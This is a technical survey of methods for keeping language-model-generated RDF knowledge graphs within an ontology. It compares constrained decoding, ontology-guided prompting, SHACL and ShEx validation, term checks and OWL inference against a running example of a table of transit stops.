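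The usual remedy for a forced choice is to add a value such as "none of these" to the list. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Janghoon Lee, 2026) tested this on a similar problem, in which a model picks one of ten tools (programs it can call, such as a weather service) to handle a request, or answers "None". Half of the 400 items had a suitable tool. For the other half, the correct answer was "None", and the prompts included two worked examples with that answer. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed when the model was restricted to the ten names and "None" instead of writing freely.

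| Model | Language of request | No tool fits | A tool fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | English | −29.5 | +17.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Korean | −0.5 | +20.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | English | −26.5 | +11.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Korean | −24.5 | +10.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | English | −8.8 | +59.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | Korean | +1.5 | +62.7 |

The models got better at picking a tool when one was suitable but, in most cases, worse at declining when none was. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) found a similar drop for Qwen2.5 3B, from 83.6% to 60.9% on items where no tool fits.

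Part of the change in the table comes from answer length, because the constraint also cuts the answer to one line. Janghoon Lee measured that effect separately by stopping unconstrained answers after the first line. The shorter length accounts for most of the 4B model's large gain in the last column, but most or all of the English losses come from the mask itself.

One possible explanation is that the mask blocks every way of declining except "None", such as starting to explain that the tools are unsuitable. If "None" has a probability of 0.05, other ways of declining 0.50 and the weather tool 0.10, the tool is twice as likely as "None" after masking, even though the model gave declining a total probability of 0.55. An exploratory analysis in the same study is consistent with this. When the mask removed less than about half of the model's probability, the amount removed was a weak predictor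 of whether the answer would get worse, but above that point it was a strong one.

So a "none" value is necessary, but small models underuse it. The loss was smallest for the largest model, and a test with current large models might find no loss. An engine could also record how much probability the mask removed at each choice and send the extreme cases to a person. That signal would be noisy, since the mask removed 0.68 in the harmless `ex:hasParentStation` example and 0.97 in the harmful one.

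### Do format restrictions harm reasoning?

This dispute began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which compared free text with several ways of requiring a format. Accuracy on maths and other reasoning tasks generally fell as the restrictions tightened, but on classification tasks strict JSON often did as well as free text or better. One cause of the lower accuracy on reasoning tasks was the order of the fields. When asked to join the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always wrote the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not help.

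Will Kurt, who works at .txt, the company behind the Outlines engine, replied in *Say What You Mean*, blaming the results on poor prompts, missing context and badly designed schemas. Geng and colleagues then ran three reasoning tasks with Kurt's prompts and a schema that put the reasoning before the answer. With Llama 3.1 8B, every engine did at least as well as unconstrained output, and Guidance did 3 to 4 points better on each task. Both replies come from people with a stake in constrained decoding, as Geng and colleagues publish their benchmark through the Guidance project. An independent post on dylancastillo.co, *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024), finds Kurt's criticisms compelling, but its title suggests that the author still sees a problem.

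Later work separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it, which early studies had mixed together. Lee and colleagues tested ten models on maths, science, logic and writing. Among the six open models, asking for a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, compared with 1.6 for the constrained-decoding engine. Newer commercial models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 lost almost no accuracy when the format was JSON.

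Other results conflict sharply, even for the same model. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B scored 80.5% on school maths problems when the prompt asked for JSON and 55.2% when the engine enforced it, but Geng and colleagues found that enforcement improved the same model's score on the same benchmark. For Qwen3 8B, enforcement lowered the score by only 1.2 points. The two studies used different prompts and grammars, and these differences probably matter more than the model.

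Claude Haiku 4.5 is another example. In *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026), its accuracy on hard maths problems fell from 88.7% to 52.5% when it was asked to answer in JSON, even without an engine enforcing the format. But Fan's schema also required the known values, the approach and a verification of each step, while Lee and colleagues required only a field for the reasoning and one for the answer. Many of the answers in Fan's test also ran into the length limit. Fan also reports a drop from 96.2% to 91.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 on competition problems, but that is a difference of seven answers out of 133 and could easily be chance.

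Researchers agree more on the remedy, which is to let the model reason in free text before it formats the answer. When Lee and colleagues used a second call to format a free-text answer, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell significantly in 2. For two weaker models, Fan recovered 80% to 87% of the lost accuracy by asking for the reasoning first and the JSON afterwards.

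Copying values from a table takes much less reasoning than competition maths, and Lee and colleagues expect smaller losses on simple extraction. They exclude constraints that specify what is correct rather than how to present it. A list of permitted properties is such a constraint, so their low figure for the loss caused by the engine does not apply when the model must choose between `ex:name` and `ex:parentStation`.

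## Does putting the ontology in the prompt keep the output within it?

A pipeline can copy the ontology, or part of it, into the prompt and tell the model to use only the terms in it, rather than enforcing a list of permitted properties. This works with any model that accepts a long prompt and needs no constrained-decoding engine. The prompt can also explain what a property means and how to combine it with others, which a grammar can't. But the model can still write any token, so the prompt doesn't guarantee that the output stays within the ontology.

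### What goes into the prompt

*Constraining LLM-Based RDF Generation with Ontology-Guided Prompting in Urban Agriculture* (Nascimento and Oliveira, 2026) uses such a prompt to turn seed companies' web pages about crop varieties into Turtle. The table lists the prompt's main parts, with equivalents for the table of stops.

| Part | Crop varieties | Table of stops |
|---|---|---|
| Source restriction | Use only the web page | Use only the table |
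| Definitions | Classes such as `Cultivar` and `Product`, with the properties of each | `ex:Stop`, `ex:Station`, `ex:name` and `ex:parentStation` |
| Ready-made instances | Months, regions of Brazil, plant species | `ex:st8` and `ex:st9` |
| Worked examples | Correct Turtle for a size or a harvest time | Correct Turtle for one row |
| Prefixes | The full form of each | The full form of `ex:` |

The prompt needs worked examples because a model given only the vocabulary has to guess how the terms fit together. In this ontology, a length of 17 to 19 cm takes several triples, which link a node for the quantity to its kind (length), unit (centimetres), minimum and maximum.

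The ready-made instances keep separate outputs compatible. If the model created a new node for March on every page, a query for everything farmers can plant in March would miss most of the answers.

The prompt in *LEC-KG* (2026), a system for building graphs about the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, lists common paraphrases of relations, such as "sourced from" for `dataSourceOf`. It also has the model choose one of eight broad categories first and then a relation within it.

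### Definitions, instances and examples

Nascimento and Oliveira tested their prompt on 42 web pages with Claude. The baseline prompt contained the names of the ontology's classes and properties, but no worked examples, ready-made instances or prefixes. They compared the output of both prompts with a graph they had made by hand.

| Measure | Names only | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|
| SHACL violations | 188 | 54 |
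| Precision (share of the output's triples that are in the reference graph) | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| Recall (share of the reference graph's triples that are in the output) | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| Hallucination rate (share of the output's triples without support) | 0.65 | 0.03 |

The drop in violations understates the improvement because the full prompt produced a much larger graph. Recall divided by precision gives the size of the output relative to the reference graph, which is about 29% for the baseline and 99% for the full prompt, so violations per triple fell by a factor of about 12. However, neither graph conformed to the SHACL shapes, although Nascimento and Oliveira also write of "full SHACL conformity" in describing their results.

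The baseline's recall of 0.10 may understate how many facts Claude read correctly, because a correct fact in the wrong form doesn't match the reference triples. For example, "17 to 19 cm" written as a plain string would match none of them. In both columns the hallucination rate is exactly one minus precision, which suggests that correct facts in the wrong arrangement also counted as hallucinations. Much of the gain probably comes from teaching Claude the conventions of the reference graph. That is useful because queries depend on those conventions, but it is different from reading the page more accurately.

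The full prompt also changed several things at once. Sbodio, Martínez Galindo and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting ontology-compliant knowledge from scientific text describing irradiated materials*, varied the parts separately, in 168 combinations of prompt and model. Six open models extracted graphs from 111 passages about materials for fusion reactors, using an ontology of 14 classes and 38 properties. The score for each passage is a normalised edit distance:

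$$\text{NGED} = \frac{\text{cost of editing the output into the correct graph}}{\text{cost of deleting the output and building the correct graph from nothing}}$$

A distance of 0 means the graphs are identical. With a limit of 0.1, the best combination without worked examples succeeded on 15.3% of the passages, and the best combination with them succeeded on 45.9%. With a looser limit of 0.2, the figures were 36.0% and 67.6%.

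Even 15.3% overstates how well the prompts without examples worked. The benchmark deliberately includes 14 irrelevant passages among its 111, for which the correct output is no graph. A program that always returned nothing would therefore score 12.6%, assuming an empty answer counts as correct for those passages. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored exactly 12.6% in all eight combinations that gave it the ontology in Turtle without examples. Although these prompts contained the whole ontology, the models got almost none of the relevant passages nearly right.

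Examples may help somewhat more in this test than they would elsewhere. To build the answer key, Sbodio and colleagues had a model draft the graphs from a prompt containing the same 15 examples, and experts then corrected the drafts. The examples and the key therefore probably share conventions that a model could not infer from the ontology.

Sbodio and colleagues found that ready-made instances made no significant difference in most comparisons. This doesn't contradict the crop study's reason for using them, because Sbodio and colleagues scored each passage separately, and that can't show whether two passages use the same IRI for the same thing.

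The format of the ontology mattered mainly when the prompt had no examples. In that case, BAML, a compact notation for type definitions, did better than Turtle at limits of 0.2 and above. For projects without examples, Sbodio and colleagues suggest generating rough graphs with such a prompt, asking experts to correct them, and using 10 to 15 of the corrected graphs as examples.

### Invented properties despite the ontology

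How well a model keeps to the listed properties depends a lot on the model. Wesslund, Stenström and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Triplet Extraction from Financial Reports*, gave two models the same instructions, examples and ontology, and asked them to extract triples from the annual reports of Volvo and Elekta, five sentences at a time. They had written the ontology by hand from the Volvo report alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash invented no properties. Llama 4 Maverick invented the property in 7.3% of its triples on Volvo and 10.6% on Elekta.

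Their example of an invented property is `driven_by`, from a sentence about net cash "largely driven by investing activities". The sentence expresses that relation, but the ontology has no term for it. The model should have left the fact out, but it used a natural name for it, much like the invented `ex:openingYear` for the stops.

Llama also stopped inventing properties when each report had its own automatically generated ontology. Gemini read the report piece by piece and proposed the types and relations the text required, and the pipeline added them to the ontology before extraction began. Wesslund and colleagues attribute the improvement to the ontology's smaller size, which leaves fewer similar terms to confuse. A simpler explanation is that the model rarely needed a new term because the ontology already had one for nearly everything in the text. Their experiment doesn't show which explanation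 is right.

This solution also gives up much of the purpose of an ontology, because each report gets its own vocabulary and a query written for Volvo's graph may not work on Elekta's. Selecting the relevant part of a fixed ontology, as a team at Bosch has done for mappings, keeps the shared terms.

Tiwari, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Aware Prompting for Knowledge Graph Construction from Text*, combined three prompts with a filter and tested them on Text2KGBench, a benchmark of short sentences with 29 small ontologies. All three prompts used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters:

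- The tree-search prompt builds a set of triples in steps. The model scores each partial set for its support in the text and its fit with the ontology, and the program drops sets that score below 0.7.
- The schema prompt lists the subject and object classes of every property, gives one example, and asks for a supporting quotation with each triple.
- The relaxed prompt asks for plain triples, without scores or quotations.

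The table shows the share of triples whose property is in the ontology, and F1, a combined measure of precision and recall. In each cell, the first figure is for the 19 DBpedia ontologies and the second is for the 10 Wikidata ontologies.

| Set-up | Property in ontology | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search alone | 99%, 94% | 0.65, 0.54 |
| Schema prompt alone | 86%, 77% | 0.42, 0.29 |
| Relaxed prompt alone | 99%, 94% | 0.66, 0.50 |
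| All three, no filter | 92%, 83% | 0.64, 0.52 |
| All three, with filter | 98%, 91% | 0.69, 0.54 |

The prompt with the most explicit schema did worst, probably because it ran on the ordinary model, while the other two got their triples from a version that Tiwari and colleagues had trained further on the benchmark's training sentences. The model seems to have learned the vocabulary better from that training than from a description in the prompt. The schema prompt's results are therefore the closest thing in this study to a test of prompting alone. With that prompt, 14% and 23% of the 8-billion-parameter model's triples fell outside the ontology.

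The filter accepts a triple as soon as it passes one of three tests. The first requires that at least two prompts produced the triple and that its subject and object closely match words in the text. The second scores the supporting quotation, with weights of 0.40 for containing the subject, property and object together, 0.25 for containing the subject, 0.25 for containing the object and 0.10 for being concise. The threshold is 0.9, so the quotation must contain all three parts. The third compares mainly the subject and object with the text.

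None of these tests looks up the property in the ontology, and Tiwari and colleagues state that the filter does not do full OWL reasoning. Fault 7, the wrong parent station, would probably pass, because s1 and st8 both appear in the table. An invented property between two names from the text can pass for the same reason. The filter still raised the share of triples with permitted properties, probably because two prompts rarely invent the same name.

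The main result, F1 scores up to 2.3 times those of the baselines, is weak evidence about current systems because two of the four baselines, Alpaca-LoRA and Vicuna, are 13-billion-parameter models from 2023, and the other two are smaller and no newer. The conformance figures also cover only the choice of property. In the French legal graph, most properties were in the ontology too, but far fewer triples connected a permitted pair of classes.

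### When a schema makes the output worse

In the experiments so far, more guidance mostly helped, but *Format-Constraint Coupling in Knowledge Graph Construction from Matrix-Layout Statistical Tables* (Qi, Ye and Feng, 2026) reports a case where adding a schema removed nearly all the correct facts. The tables have a row for each country and a column for each year. The program LightRAG cuts the file into pieces and asks a model, Claude Haiku 4.5 in the main experiments, for the entities and relations in each piece. The schema, which is simpler than an ontology, lists entity types and specifies which column holds the subject and which hold values.

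Qi and colleagues tested two changes, separately and together, in a 2×2 design. One change rewrites each row so that every number has a label, as in "Country_Code: CHN, 2020: 1411778724". Without it, the input looks something like "CHN 1411778724 71.4". The other change adds the schema to the prompt. The table shows the percentage of facts for which the graph linked the right country, year and value.

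| Data | Neither | Row format only | Schema only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy (WHO) | 16.7 | 1.3 | 48.0 | 100 | +0.67 |
| Child mortality (World Bank) | 47.3 | 76.0 | 0.0 | 100 | +0.71 |
| Population (World Bank) | 18.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 100 | +1.18 |
| Maternal mortality (World Bank) | 78.7 | 82.7 | 0.0 | 96.7 | +0.93 |

The interaction term measures how far the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects. With $F$ as the share of correct facts,

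$$\Delta = F_{\text{both}} - F_{\text{format}} - F_{\text{schema}} + F_{\text{neither}}$$

For the population data, the term is $1.000 - 0.000 - 0.007 + 0.187 = 1.180$. It would be zero if the two changes acted independently, and it can exceed 1 only when each change on its own does worse than no change. The term was positive for all six tables in the experiment, and clearly positive for four.

The schema without the row format failed in two ways. On the population data, the model made entities out of numbers. It created 15,782 entities, against 4,548 with both the schema and the row format, and 10,870 of them were individual values with no link to a country. About 69% of the entities had a type that the schema allowed, so a type check would have accepted most of this useless graph. On the life expectancy data, 43.6% of the model's responses were empty, although the schema still raised the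 overall share of correct facts from 16.7% to 48.0%.

Further tests suggest that the model uses column names in the schema to locate values in the data. When the input was a table with the heading "Country Name", a schema that referred to "Country Name" scored 100% on the life expectancy data, and one that referred to "Country Code" scored 0%. With labelled rows, Qi and colleagues could delete the reference to the country column without lowering the score on the same data, but referring to a different existing column, "Indicator Code", reduced it to 40%. On the child mortality data, anything except the exact column name scored 0%.

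The effect has limits. On a table of crime statistics with one value per row, the baseline found 41.0% of the facts and the schema alone found 57.1%, but the schema with the row format found none. Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5-mini failed in the same way on the population data, finding 7.7% of the facts with the schema alone, but it reached 96.3% on life expectancy. Gemini Flash did badly on both mortality tables even with the matching format, finding 2% and 4% of the facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a larger model, found 66.7% on life expectancy with the schema alone, compared with Haiku's 48.0%, so stronger models may suffer less.

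Most such tables don't need a language model. A deterministic parser that enumerates rows and columns captured at least 96% of the facts on five of seven datasets. It captured only 68% on life expectancy and 73% on child mortality, which Qi and colleagues attribute to ambiguity in large tables. That explanation is doubtful because their answer key for these two tables came from a script that looked up each cell by row and column. Ordinary code can evidently get every fact right, so the shortfall more likely comes from this parser or the scoring.

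The crop study and the table study differ in what the model lacked. A crop page describes a variety in words, so the model could usually identify what each number measured, but it needed worked examples to show how to arrange the triples. In the table study, the tables were cut into pieces that often no longer showed which country or year a number belonged to. The schema required countries and years but didn't supply the missing ones.

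The studies also used different baselines. Nascimento and Oliveira's baseline prompt already contained the ontology's vocabulary, so their gain measures the effect of adding patterns and examples. Qi and colleagues compared a schema with LightRAG's generic types, such as person and organisation, and their schema prompt kept LightRAG's general-purpose example.

### Why errors become rarer but remain possible

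Text in the prompt changes the model's probabilities but sets none of them to zero. Including the ontology might lower the probability of `ex:hasParentStation` from 0.55 to 0.001, but a file with thousands of triples could still contain it.

For the same reason, a measured rate of zero, like Gemini's in the financial reports, is weaker than a guarantee. If a model makes independent errors at a rate $p$ per triple, the chance of seeing none in $n$ triples is $(1-p)^n$, which is above 5% when $p$ is below roughly $3/n$. A test that finds no invented properties in 600 triples is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 200. A different model or a less suitable ontology can also raise the rate.

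A prompt can make all seven faults in the stop table less likely, whereas a mask excludes a few of them completely. An example in Turtle reduces the chance of a missing quotation mark, and definitions reduce the chance of invented terms. The prompt can also state the rules about names and parents. It helps least with fault 7, because the ontology doesn't record which station s1 belongs to, so the prompt can only tell the model to follow the table.

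A prompt also leaves invented properties such as `ex:openingYear` visible to a term check. *pro-team at LLMs4OL 2026 Tasks Flagship and Reuse* (2026) describes a system that compares the output with the vocabulary by exact match and drops any invalid triple. This catches every invented property, including those that Tiwari and colleagues' filter let through. But it would also drop `ex:s1 ex:hasParentStation ex:st9`, which has the right station but the wrong property name, leaving s1 without a parent. The later checks would not detect the loss, because no rule in the stop ontology requires a parent. A pipeline can keep a record of the rejected triples by logging them or returning them to the model for correction.

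## What does constraint validation catch?

A SHACL validator can check whether a finished file follows a rule such as "exactly one name per stop", which a prompt can state but not verify. It takes the triples the model wrote (the data graph) and a second graph of rules (the shapes graph), and returns a report of the violations. The rules are also RDF, so an engineer can write them in Turtle.

### A shape for stops

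A shape combines a target, which selects the nodes to check, with constraints on those nodes. This one covers the rules for the stop table:

```
ex:StopShape a sh:NodeShape ;
    sh:targetClass ex:Stop ;
    sh:property [ sh:path ex:name ;
                  sh:minCount 1 ;
                  sh:maxCount 1 ] ;
    sh:property [ sh:path ex:parentStation ;
                  sh:maxCount 1 ;
                  sh:class ex:Station ] .
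```

The target, `sh:targetClass`, selects every node of type `ex:Stop`. Each `sh:property` block is a property shape, which follows one property (`sh:path`) from the selected node and constrains its values. `sh:minCount` and `sh:maxCount` limit the number of values, and `sh:class` requires each value to belong to a given class. A target can also list individual nodes or select every subject or object of a given property.

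The 2017 standard from W3C defines the report as well. For fault 6, where the parent of s1 is another stop, the report marks the graph as non-conforming and lists one violation with these main fields:

| Field | Content for fault 6 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `sh:focusNode` | `ex:s1` | The node that broke the rule |
| `sh:resultPath` | `ex:parentStation` | The property concerned |
| `sh:value` | `ex:s2` | The offending value |
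| `sh:sourceConstraintComponent` | `sh:ClassConstraintComponent` | The kind of constraint, here `sh:class` |

That is enough for a person to find the error or for a program to send it back to the model. But when a node has too many values, as in fault 5, the report gives the node and the property but not the surplus value, because a count can't show which of the two parents is wrong.

### The seven faults

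| Fault | Result with this shape |
|---|---|
| 1. Missing quotation mark | The parser stops, so there is no graph to validate |
| 2. `ex:hasParentStation` | Passes |
| 3. `ex:TransitStop` | Passes |
| 4. No name | Violation of `sh:minCount` |
| 5. Two parents | Violation of `sh:maxCount` |
| 6. Parent is a stop | Violation of `sh:class` |
| 7. Wrong station | Passes |

The shape also catches a link to an undefined station such as st10, an error outside the seven. `sh:class` requires the data to contain a triple that gives the value its type, and st10 has none. If the model also writes `ex:st10 a ex:Station`, the invented station passes.

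Fault 2 passes because the shape allows a stop to have no parent and to have properties the shape doesn't list. With `sh:minCount 1` on `ex:parentStation`, the validator reports that s1 has no parent, but it also reports every stop that really has none. With `sh:closed true`, it rejects any property the shape doesn't list, apart from exceptions such as `rdf:type` (written `a` in Turtle). This second report is more useful because it includes the invented property and its value, st9. But a closed shape also rejects legitimate properties, such as a comment on a stop, until someone adds them to the list.

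Fault 7 passes under every version of the shape, since the validator never reads the table.

### When the validator checks nothing

Fault 3 produces the most misleading pass. The shape selects nodes of type `ex:Stop`, and s1 now has the type `ex:TransitStop`, so the validator skips it. The result would be the same if s1 also had no name and five parents.

This follows from what validity means in SHACL. Ahmetaj, Hose and colleagues (2025), in *Common Foundations for SHACL, ShEx, and PG-Schema*, treat a schema as a set of pairs $(\mathit{sel}, \varphi)$, where $\mathit{sel}$ is the selector and $\varphi$ the shape. A graph $G$ is valid if, for every node $v$ and every pair,

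$$G, v \models \mathit{sel} \;\Rightarrow\; G, v \models \varphi$$

A node must satisfy the shape only if the selector matches it, so any other node passes regardless of its contents. If a model types every stop as `ex:TransitStop` and the selector doesn't match that class, the graph conforms even though no stop was checked. The minimal report for a valid graph contains just `sh:conforms true`, whether the validator checked a million nodes or none. A pipeline should count the selected nodes separately and treat zero as a failure.

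A correct class can cause the same problem. Suppose the model rightly assigns s1 the class `ex:TerminalStop`, which the ontology defines as a subclass of `ex:Stop`. The validator selects s1 only if it finds the triple that links the two classes, and under the 2017 standard, it looks for that triple in the data graph. If the pipeline passes in the model's output without the ontology, the validator skips s1. W3C's *SHACL 1.2 Core* (2026), a working draft of the next version, recommends an option to read these subclass triples from the shapes graph too. It also adds a setting for closed shapes, `sh:ByTypes`, that collects the permitted properties from all of a node's classes and their superclasses, so an engineer would not have to repeat the properties of `ex:Stop` in the shape for `ex:TerminalStop`.

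Better targets can shrink the gap. One method is to count. The rule below starts at the class `ex:Stop`, follows the type property backwards to all its members and requires exactly two of them:

```
ex:StopCount a sh:NodeShape ;
    sh:targetNode ex:Stop ;
    sh:property [ sh:path [ sh:inversePath rdf:type ] ;
                  sh:minCount 2 ;
                  sh:maxCount 2 ] .
```

It catches fault 3, because only s2 still has the right type, and the omission of s2, which passes every other rule. The number has to come from the source, and ordinary code can get it by counting rows.

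A program could also list `ex:s1` and `ex:s2` as targets by name. The standard allows a target that doesn't occur in the data graph, so if s2 were missing, the validator would report it as a stop without a name. The program could add a rule that the parent of s1 must be st9, which would catch fault 7. But a program that can read the parent column reliably could write the triple itself, leaving little for the model to do. Free text has no such list of rows.

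### The term check

The term check is the more general remedy for faults 2 and 3 because it looks up the terms in every triple and so doesn't depend on targets.

Tesseract Academy's *The open-world hole* compares ordinary hand-written SHACL shapes with the term check. The test used three vocabularies: schema.org (used to label website content), IES4, and a pair of biology ontologies from the OBO Foundry. For each vocabulary, a script generated 100 clean graphs and 100 copies with one or two fabricated terms added, such as `schema:priceBracket` (the real property is `schema:priceRange`). The SHACL shapes passed all 300 faulty graphs, which contained 418 fabricated terms. The term check flagged all 300 and raised no false alarms on the 300 clean graphs.

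The definitions nearly guarantee these results. The script confirmed that each fabricated term was absent from the vocabulary, so a working lookup would almost certainly flag it. The clean graphs used only declared terms, so they contained nothing to flag by mistake. The fabricated terms were also added to correct records, whereas in fault 2 the invented property replaces the correct one, and a shape that requires the correct property would catch the error. Ordinary shapes might therefore catch some of the invented terms in real model output. Tesseract Academy, which also develops the term check, constructed the errors itself and plans a follow-up with output from language models.

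The false-alarm rate will be higher on real data than on these clean graphs, because published graphs often use undefined terms, as in the web crawl mentioned earlier.

Tesseract Academy's claim that SHACL "cannot catch" a fabricated term is also too strong. The following shape catches faults 2 and 3:

```
ex:TermShape a sh:NodeShape ;
    sh:targetSubjectsOf rdf:type ;
    sh:closed true ;
    sh:property [ sh:path rdf:type ;
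                  sh:in ( ex:Stop ex:Station ) ] ;
    sh:property [ sh:path ex:name ] ;
    sh:property [ sh:path ex:parentStation ] .
```

A SHACL shape can select every node that has a type and use `sh:in` to restrict that type to a list. A script could generate such a shape from any ontology. The shape still skips nodes without a type, and the ontology has to stay out of the data graph, or the validator would report the ontology's own declarations. A separate lookup is simpler, but shapes usually miss types outside the list because of how people write them more than because of limits in SHACL.

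Tesseract Academy uses "open-world" to mean that SHACL accepts any triple that no shape covers. The term can also mislead, because SHACL treats a missing name as an error, which is a closed-world assumption.

Tesseract Academy's term check examines only IRIs whose namespace (the long form behind a prefix) belongs to the ontology or to a list the user supplies. This avoids flagging the names of individual things, provided they have their own namespace. In the stop table, `ex:s1` and `ex:Stop` share a prefix, so the check should look only at properties and at classes after `rdf:type`. If the model writes the long form of a prefix incorrectly, all terms with that prefix fall outside the namespaces the check examines, and it ignores them. Rejecting unknown namespaces closes that gap.

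A term check establishes only that a term exists, not whether it fits. If the model writes `ex:s1 a ex:Station` and keeps the rest of the record, the term check passes because the class exists. SHACL validation also passes because the stop shape doesn't select s1. A shape that targets every subject of `ex:parentStation` and requires it to be a stop would catch the error, and so would an OWL reasoner.

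### ShEx and JSON Schema

Shape Expressions (ShEx) is the other main language for validating RDF. According to the book *Validating RDF data*, W3C's working group initially expected SHACL to unify the existing approaches, but core differences kept SHACL and ShEx separate. The two are nearly interchangeable for the stop table. A ShEx schema can state the same rules about names and parents, and a separate list called a shape map pairs nodes with shapes. If the shape map selects nodes by class, the validator misses fault 3, as in SHACL. If the map names s1 directly and the shape requires the type `ex:Stop`, the validator reports the fault. A SHACL rule can describe a complex path with a regular expression, such as "follow this property any number of times", which can matter in larger graphs. Ahmetaj and colleagues point out that ShEx has no such feature.

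JSON Schema applies to documents instead of graphs, which removes the selection problem. If the schema describes a list called `stops`, the validator checks every item in that list because of its position, whatever it contains. An item with the kind "TransitStop" fails the check against a list of permitted kinds instead of being skipped. Extra fields pass by default, as in SHACL, until the engineer sets `additionalProperties` to false. Standard JSON Schema is weak at checking links between parts of a document. It can require a parent to be a string, but it can't require that string to match the id of a station elsewhere in the file. To catch fault 6, a program has to copy the station ids into the schema or check the links itself.

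### Who writes the shapes?

All of these checks depend on the quality of their rules. Domain experts usually know the rules in ordinary language, and engineers translate them into shapes, which is slow. Several tools derive shapes from existing material instead. *NL2SHACL-Bench* lists Astrea, which converts OWL axioms into shapes; sheXer, which infers shapes from the patterns in a graph; and QSE, which does the same for very large graphs and filters out patterns with weak support.

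Each source limits what the shapes can contain. The stop ontology has axioms about classes and parents but none about names, so a tool that reads the ontology can't produce the rule that catches fault 4. A tool that learns from data can also learn errors in the data. If a model wrote `ex:hasParentStation` in every row, the derived shape would include that property, and the validator would accept the mistake. Such tools also tend to produce many candidate shapes, which someone has to review.

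A language model can translate the experts' rules directly. In *Text2SHACL*, a master's thesis at Leuphana University, Appold (2025) tested this on 21 German texts about who qualifies for social benefits. Seven open models received the text and an ontology and wrote shapes that should accept eligible applicants and reject the rest. Appold had written the correct shapes by hand and ran both sets on 314 invented applicant profiles.

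Without worked examples, the best model on syntax, Mistral Large, wrote well-formed shapes 64% of the time, and the weakest two did so about 14% of the time. Even the well-formed shapes were mostly useless. The ones from Qwen 2.5 72B accepted every eligible applicant, but fewer than 2% of those accepted were eligible. The cause is probably the same as for fault 3. Most models left out the target or chose the wrong one, so the validator selected no applicants to check and accepted them all.

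The exception was QwQ, a reasoning model that usually wrote the right target. Its well-formed shapes agreed with Appold's on 94% of the profiles. That figure overstates its performance, because almost all the profiles were ineligible for any given benefit, so a shape that rejects nearly everyone would score well. QwQ's F1 on the eligible applicants was only 0.10.

Worked examples corrected almost all the targeting errors, so the shapes now checked the applicants, but often against the wrong conditions. The best overall F1 was still only 0.33, from Mistral Large with examples that showed the reasoning step by step.

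These models date from 2024 and early 2025. The newer ones in *NL2SHACL-Bench* rarely make syntax errors, but errors of meaning remain, especially in rules with conditions or complex paths:

| The rule needs | What models wrote | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| A condition ("if A, then B") | B without the condition | Correct data fails |
| No minimum | `sh:minCount 1` | Correct data fails |
| A data type, such as a decimal number | No data type | Wrong data passes |
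| A path followed backwards | An ordinary class target | A different rule |

The last row affects the counting rule for stops, which depends on following `rdf:type` backwards. An engineer who asked a model for that rule might get an ordinary shape for stops without the count.

The benchmark is also easier than practice, partly because the prompts contained the exact ontology terms. A language model that had seen the correct shapes also wrote most of the descriptions, and two people then edited them to cover every constraint. Real rules are vaguer, and Appold found that some benefit rules, such as those that leave a decision to an official's discretion, can't be fully expressed in SHACL's core language.

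Errors that make a SHACL shape too strict tend to be noticed, because correct data fails and someone complains, but errors that make it too loose tend to be missed. Invented SHACL terms cause the second kind of error. For example, `sh:condition` parses and can pass W3C's own shapes for checking shapes, but a validator has no constraint to run for it, so the rule has no effect. A term check on the shapes catches this only if it covers SHACL's own namespace, which Tesseract Academy's version exempts.

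Ill-formed shapes pose a related risk because the standard doesn't define the result of validating against them. It recommends that the validator stop with a failure, but doesn't require it to check whether shapes are well-formed.

*NL2SHACL-Bench* compares a model's shapes with correct ones in two ways. The first runs both sets on a sample graph and compares the violations. This can miss a wrong target, because a shape that selects no nodes reports no violations, which counts as agreement if the correct shape finds none either. The second translates both sets into logic and uses a theorem prover to check whether any graph could give different results for the two sets. It detected wrong targets and the unrequested `sh:minCount 1`, but ran out of time on many of the shapes for public procurement.

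A project that asks a model to write shapes has no correct set to compare them with, but it can test them on data with known answers, much as Appold did with the applicant profiles. For the stop table, the shapes should accept the correct file and reject faults 4, 5 and 6. An expert can write such cases without knowing SHACL. The tests catch missing targets as well as missing rules, because either one can let a faulty file pass.

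## What does OWL inference add, and why does it miss errors people expect it to catch?

A SHACL validator checks the triples in a file, whereas an OWL reasoner also works out what else must be true if those triples and the ontology are true. This lets it catch a model's error of typing s1 as a station, which the stop shape and the term check both miss. The domain axiom makes anything with a parent station a stop, so the reasoner derives that s1 is both a stop and a station, which the disjointness axiom rules out.

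The same kind of derivation also explains why reasoners miss errors. From the range axiom for `ex:parentStation`, an OWL reasoner derives that every value is a station, whereas people used to databases often expect the axiom to ban values that aren't stations. If the model links s1 to the undefined station st10, SHACL reports a violation, but the reasoner adds the triple `ex:st10 a ex:Station`. W3C's 2017 SHACL standard has a similar case, in which a person works for `ex:UntypedCompany`, which has no type in the data. The validator reports a violation, but a reasoner given a range axiom for `ex:worksFor` would fill in the type.

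### Entailment, consistency and unsatisfiable classes

OWL defines its meaning through possible worlds, which logicians call models. A possible world fixes what each name refers to, which things belong to each class and which things each property connects, in such a way that every axiom and every triple is true. An ontology $O$ and a graph $G$ together entail a statement $\alpha$ if it holds in all of these worlds:

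$$(O, G) \models \alpha \iff \alpha \text{ is true in every possible world of } (O, G)$$

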